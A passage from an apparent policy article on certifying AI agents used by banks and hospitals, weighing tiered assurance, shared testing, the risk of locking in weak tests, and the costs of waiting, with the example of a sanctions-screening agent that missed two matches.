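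Hsu and colleagues want cheap, basic assurance for low-risk agents and more expensive testing for those that could do more harm. Small institutions could share test results for the same product and pay only for checks of their own settings and staff. For agents built on a shared platform, software could produce most of the lowest-level Profile. This would save money, but that Profile contains no tests of the agent, so a small bank could get a document that adds little to the vendor's description.

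Certification could also make weak tests permanent. Once vendors have designed their agents to pass a test, they have a reason to oppose a harder one. The scenario generator that Tuan and Sanyal tested covered less than half of the regulatory requirements, and a standard built around it could leave the rest untested for years. Setting an expiry date on the test itself would help, as would requiring the certifier to replace test cases that fail to detect known faults. A certifier that discovers a flaw in a test could also lower the tier of agents certified with it.

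Waiting for better tests also carries risks, because hospitals and banks are already buying agents. Hsu and colleagues point out that customers, boards and examiners currently have to rely on what each institution says about its own agents. The buyer may also be liable for mistakes it had no good way to foresee. When the screening agent in Vietnam missed two sanctions matches, the bank was legally responsible, not the vendor, according to Tuan and Sanyal. A limited certificate stating what an assessor had tested would have given such a bank more information than a sales presentation.

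These replies are stronger for the cautious forms, where an analyst or physician might still catch an error the assessor missed. A certifier could still assess a T3 agent now, as long as the certifier was free to conclude that the evidence supports only T2.
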